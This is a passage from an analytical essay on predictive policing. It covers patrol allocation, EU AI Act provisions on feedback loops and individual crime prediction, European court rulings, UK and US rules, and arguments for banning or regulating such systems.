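where $h_i$ is the patrol time in area $i$ and $a_i$ measures how much crime patrols can prevent there. The best plan makes the last minute of patrol equally useful everywhere. That happens when $a_i/h_i$ is the same in every area, so patrol time should be proportional to $a_i$. This matches the distribution of crime only if patrols prevent the same share of crime everywhere.

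If the number of crimes prevented instead grows with the square root of patrol time, the best plan gives each area patrol time proportional to $a_i^2$. An area with 60 percent of the crime would get 69 percent of the patrols if they worked equally well in both areas, but only 36 percent if they were half as effective per crime there. Most cities do not know which curve applies to them, and it probably differs between burglary and assault.

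A city may also depart from crime shares for reasons other than efficiency. It might want to bring the risk of burglary in its worst district down to the city average, or to limit how often police stop people who live there. These are political choices, and a vendor that trains its model to predict recorded crime makes such a choice by default, even if nobody at the company or in the city has discussed it.

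### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of these systems must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

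The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. According to examples from the European Commission, it does not include forecasts of where and when burglary is likely, as long as the forecasts are not linked to identifiable people. Neighbourhood crime scores, gunshot detectors and software that schedules patrol shifts are not on the list either. The rule on feedback loops therefore does not cover place-based prediction, where researchers have studied these loops most.

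This classification could still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are not final and courts do not have to accept the Commission's interpretation.

Even for person-based systems, the rule has gaps. A score whose formula is refitted every night clearly keeps learning, but one with a fixed formula that adds a point for each police contact arguably does not, even though a higher score can lead to more contacts, which raise it further. The developer of the fixed formula would have the article's general duties on accuracy and resilience, but perhaps not the specific duty on feedback loops.

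Adaptive offenders are also hard to fit under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Article 15(5) covers outsiders who attack a system, for example by planting false training data, but a driver who takes another road to avoid a checkpoint isn't exploiting a flaw in any software. The closest duty is the general one in Article 15(4) to make systems resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with people. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret Article 15 as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance and identify several legal shortcomings in it.

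Developers must declare how accurate their systems are and how they measured this. But the developer also defines the system's purpose, so a tool that accurately predicts arrests could satisfy the requirement even if predicting arrests is a poor aim.

Developers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to catch risks from continued learning. However, a recital published on the AI Act Explorer website excludes sensitive operational data held by police from this monitoring. Patrol locations and stop records could well count as sensitive. Without them, a developer can't tell whether a prediction changed the records, so police would have to check this themselves.

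The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. A new Article 4a allows developers and users of any AI system, including a place-based one, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases. It mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs as a particular reason to do so. But it explicitly does not require anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias.

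The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which would have applied from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain predictions of individual offending | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for new police systems, including the rule on loops | 2 December 2027 |
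| The same rules for police systems already in use, if their design does not change significantly | 2 August 2030 |

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act takes full effect in 2028. It could take two years longer to apply to existing police systems.

### The ban on predicting individual offending

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The reasoning is that authorities should judge people by what they have done. The ban does not apply if the system supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

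The ban does not cover predictions about administrative offences or, in most cases, predictions about companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also place location-based prediction outside its scope. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used only for national security, but it does apply to those that police also use for ordinary law enforcement.

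Pasco County's list of likely offenders comes close to what the article describes. The exception requires verifiable facts with a direct link to a criminal activity. The list's defenders could argue that past arrests are verifiable facts, but an old arrest is weak evidence about a crime that nobody has committed yet. A European version of the Border Patrol's vehicle flags could raise the same issue if officers stopped drivers based only on their travel patterns.

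The word "solely" narrows the ban. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can fall outside it by also taking into account other factors that are real, substantial and meaningful. The system is then usually classed as high-risk. Human review can protect someone from an absurd score, but it doesn't necessarily break the feedback loop, because an officer who checks a man's file will find the police contacts that his earlier scores produced.

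Regulators have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. But about a year after the ban began to apply, nobody had announced any action under Article 5, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. This could mean that police had stopped using such systems, that regulators hadn't found them, or that few systems ever met all the ban's conditions.

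The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, an algorithm that estimated the risk of reoffending in about 44,000 cases a year. An investigation had found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law.

### Court rulings on self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered self-learning systems before the AI Act existed, in a case about airline passenger data, which EU countries screen for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The court ruled in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) that fundamental rights require countries to limit this processing to what is strictly necessary.

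The court barred the screening authorities from using machine learning that can change its own assessment criteria "without human intervention or review", according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). If the same rule applied to patrol forecasts, PredPol could not have refitted its formula every night without someone checking the result. But the ruling concerns passenger data, and how thorough the human review must be is still open to argument.

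Such a review would catch an obvious fault but might miss a feedback loop. A reviewer who sees only that the new weights fit the latest records better than the old ones will probably approve them. To detect the loop, the reviewer needs evidence from outside it.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to run automated analyses across their data to prevent crime. Hesse was already using software from the US company Palantir for this. The court found that the laws permitted very intrusive analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. It declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

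Under the court's ruling, lawmakers may still allow intrusive automated analysis if there is a sufficiently specific danger to an important interest, such as someone's life. They may set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and methods. The judges thought self-learning systems could be especially intrusive because they may depart from their original programming and become so hard to follow that the state loses control of them.

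They were also concerned that the analysis could draw in people police had no reason to suspect, including victims and witnesses. This could affect any forecast that depends on residents' reports, because some people may stop reporting burglaries if they think it will make them part of later searches for suspects.

Both rulings protect people from intrusive or uncontrolled processing of their data, but they offer less protection when police keep patrolling the same street because of a burglary forecast map that contains no names.

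### Rules in Britain and the United States

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes the country's approach as sector-led and mostly voluntary. Central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since December 2024, but police forces are not required to. The police chiefs' AI playbook advises forces to identify which groups a tool could affect and to check for racial disparities. It gives little guidance on how, and forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

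British police have a general legal duty to consider equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A claimant could make a similar argument against a force that never checked whether its forecasts were reinforcing themselves. National policy favours wider use of AI through the new PoliceAI body.

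In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards such as testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum could cover flags from the Border Patrol, unless an exemption for national security systems applies. It does not bind city police or county sheriffs, who have run most of the country's place-based systems.

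Oakland and Seattle require police to get city council approval for surveillance technology and to publish a policy on its use. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, though its council can make exceptions, and Oakland added a ban in early 2021. A ban that names a type of product may not cover the same function in the larger software suites that vendors now sell.

We can learn very little from these bans about what happens when police lose the software. Santa Cruz's police chief had already suspended its use in 2017, and Oakland had considered PredPol but decided against it. Los Angeles withdrew a system it was using, but this was in 2020, when the pandemic was changing where burglaries happened, so a simple comparison of crime before and after would mix the two effects. The withdrawal may also have changed patrols very little, since most of the visits inspectors examined had lasted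 less than a minute.

### Who can change the aim or stop the system

| Who | Power over the aim | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Police command | Can change it at any time | Can stop it at once, or restart it |
| Courts | Can rule out unlawful aims and methods | Can stop it if someone brings a successful case |
| EU regulators | Can hold a high-risk system to legal requirements | Can restrict or withdraw a system that breaks the Act |
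| Elected councils in US cities | Can set conditions for approval and funding | Can refuse, ban or stop paying |
| Residents' bodies | Usually advise | Rarely, unless the law gives them a vote |

Police chiefs can act fastest, and they have ended many of these systems. But a chief can also reverse that decision, and may not have to explain the system's aim to anyone. British forces are operationally independent, which protects investigations from political interference but also makes it harder for elected officials to control how police use a tool.

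Court cases can lead to lasting limits, as in Pasco County, but individual lawsuits are a poor way to detect a feedback loop. A driver can challenge the reason for a stop but can hardly prove from that one stop that patrols have drifted away from where crime occurs. Many people also never learn that a prediction led police to them. The German case was different because the complainants challenged the laws themselves.

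EU regulators will be able to demand documents about high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments clarify how bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain them. An equality body, for example, can ask the authority that supervises AI systems, which must get the documents from the developer or the police force if necessary. These documents would help the equality body investigate a biased risk score. But the developer of a burglary map that falls outside the high-risk list is not required to produce them.

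US councils can ask what a system is meant to achieve before police sign a contract, which is the best time to ask. But they depend heavily on what police and vendors tell them, and one approval may cover years of retraining. A council could require police to define success in advance and let the approval expire after two years unless a trial shows a benefit. Police would then have to justify keeping the system, and the council could end it without residents having to prove harm.

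Residents' groups often lack formal power but may ask more basic questions than experts do. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* cites a study by Haque and colleagues in which community members were more likely than technical and police experts to question why a crime-mapping tool was needed at all. Ziosi and Pruss found, in interviews about a crime prediction algorithm in Chicago, that community groups used evidence of its bias to argue for deeper change, while public officials used the same evidence to support existing arrangements. Publishing an audit therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will change the system.

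### Wider use, prohibition or regulation

Supporters of wider use can point out that burglary and violence often do the most damage in poor neighbourhoods, and argue that withholding effective patrols from these places is also unfair. The hot spots trials and Jabri's study both suggest that concentrated patrols can reduce crime. On this view, a city that waits for perfect evidence lets preventable crimes happen and, as Gikay argues, keeps police from gaining experience with the software.

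Most of this evidence supports sending patrols to high-crime places rather than buying predictions. Neither the Los Angeles nor the Shreveport trial showed a clear extra benefit from the predictions. Because PredPol's boxes moved so little, a department could probably get much of the same coverage from a list of hot spots that an analyst updates monthly. A limited trial would be enough to give police experience with the software.

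The case for prohibition is strongest for scores that predict what a person will do. Someone whom police visit because of a score can't prove that they would not have committed a crime. Better accuracy doesn't answer the objection that the state should have a reason for the visit connected to that person's own conduct. A second, practical argument for prohibition also applies to predictions about places. A public body that uses intrusive powers should have to show that they are useful, but police in Los Angeles and the Netherlands used predictive systems for years without establishing that they worked.

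The main argument against a ban is that police will go on predicting without the software. Officers have hunches, and analysts draw maps that can produce the same feedback loop without leaving any record of how they chose a place. This is a good argument against banning only algorithmic maps, but it is less convincing for scores of individuals. An officer who stops someone on a hunch must still give a reason that a court can examine, and a score is no substitute for that reason. Banning all individual predictions would still go too far. After a report of domestic violence, for example, assessing the danger to the victim can help police decide whether to protect them, and that assessment starts from a known incident.

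Regulation makes the most sense for place-based systems. Police have to choose where to patrol, and software can make that choice easier to inspect than an officer's judgement. A city can write down the system's aim and audit whether the system meets it. The objection is that many cities won't do this, and the EU's rule on feedback loops won't make them do it for place-based forecasts. Official approval could then make an untested system look safe. A city that can't pay for a survey or keep reliable patrol logs would do better not to buy the software.
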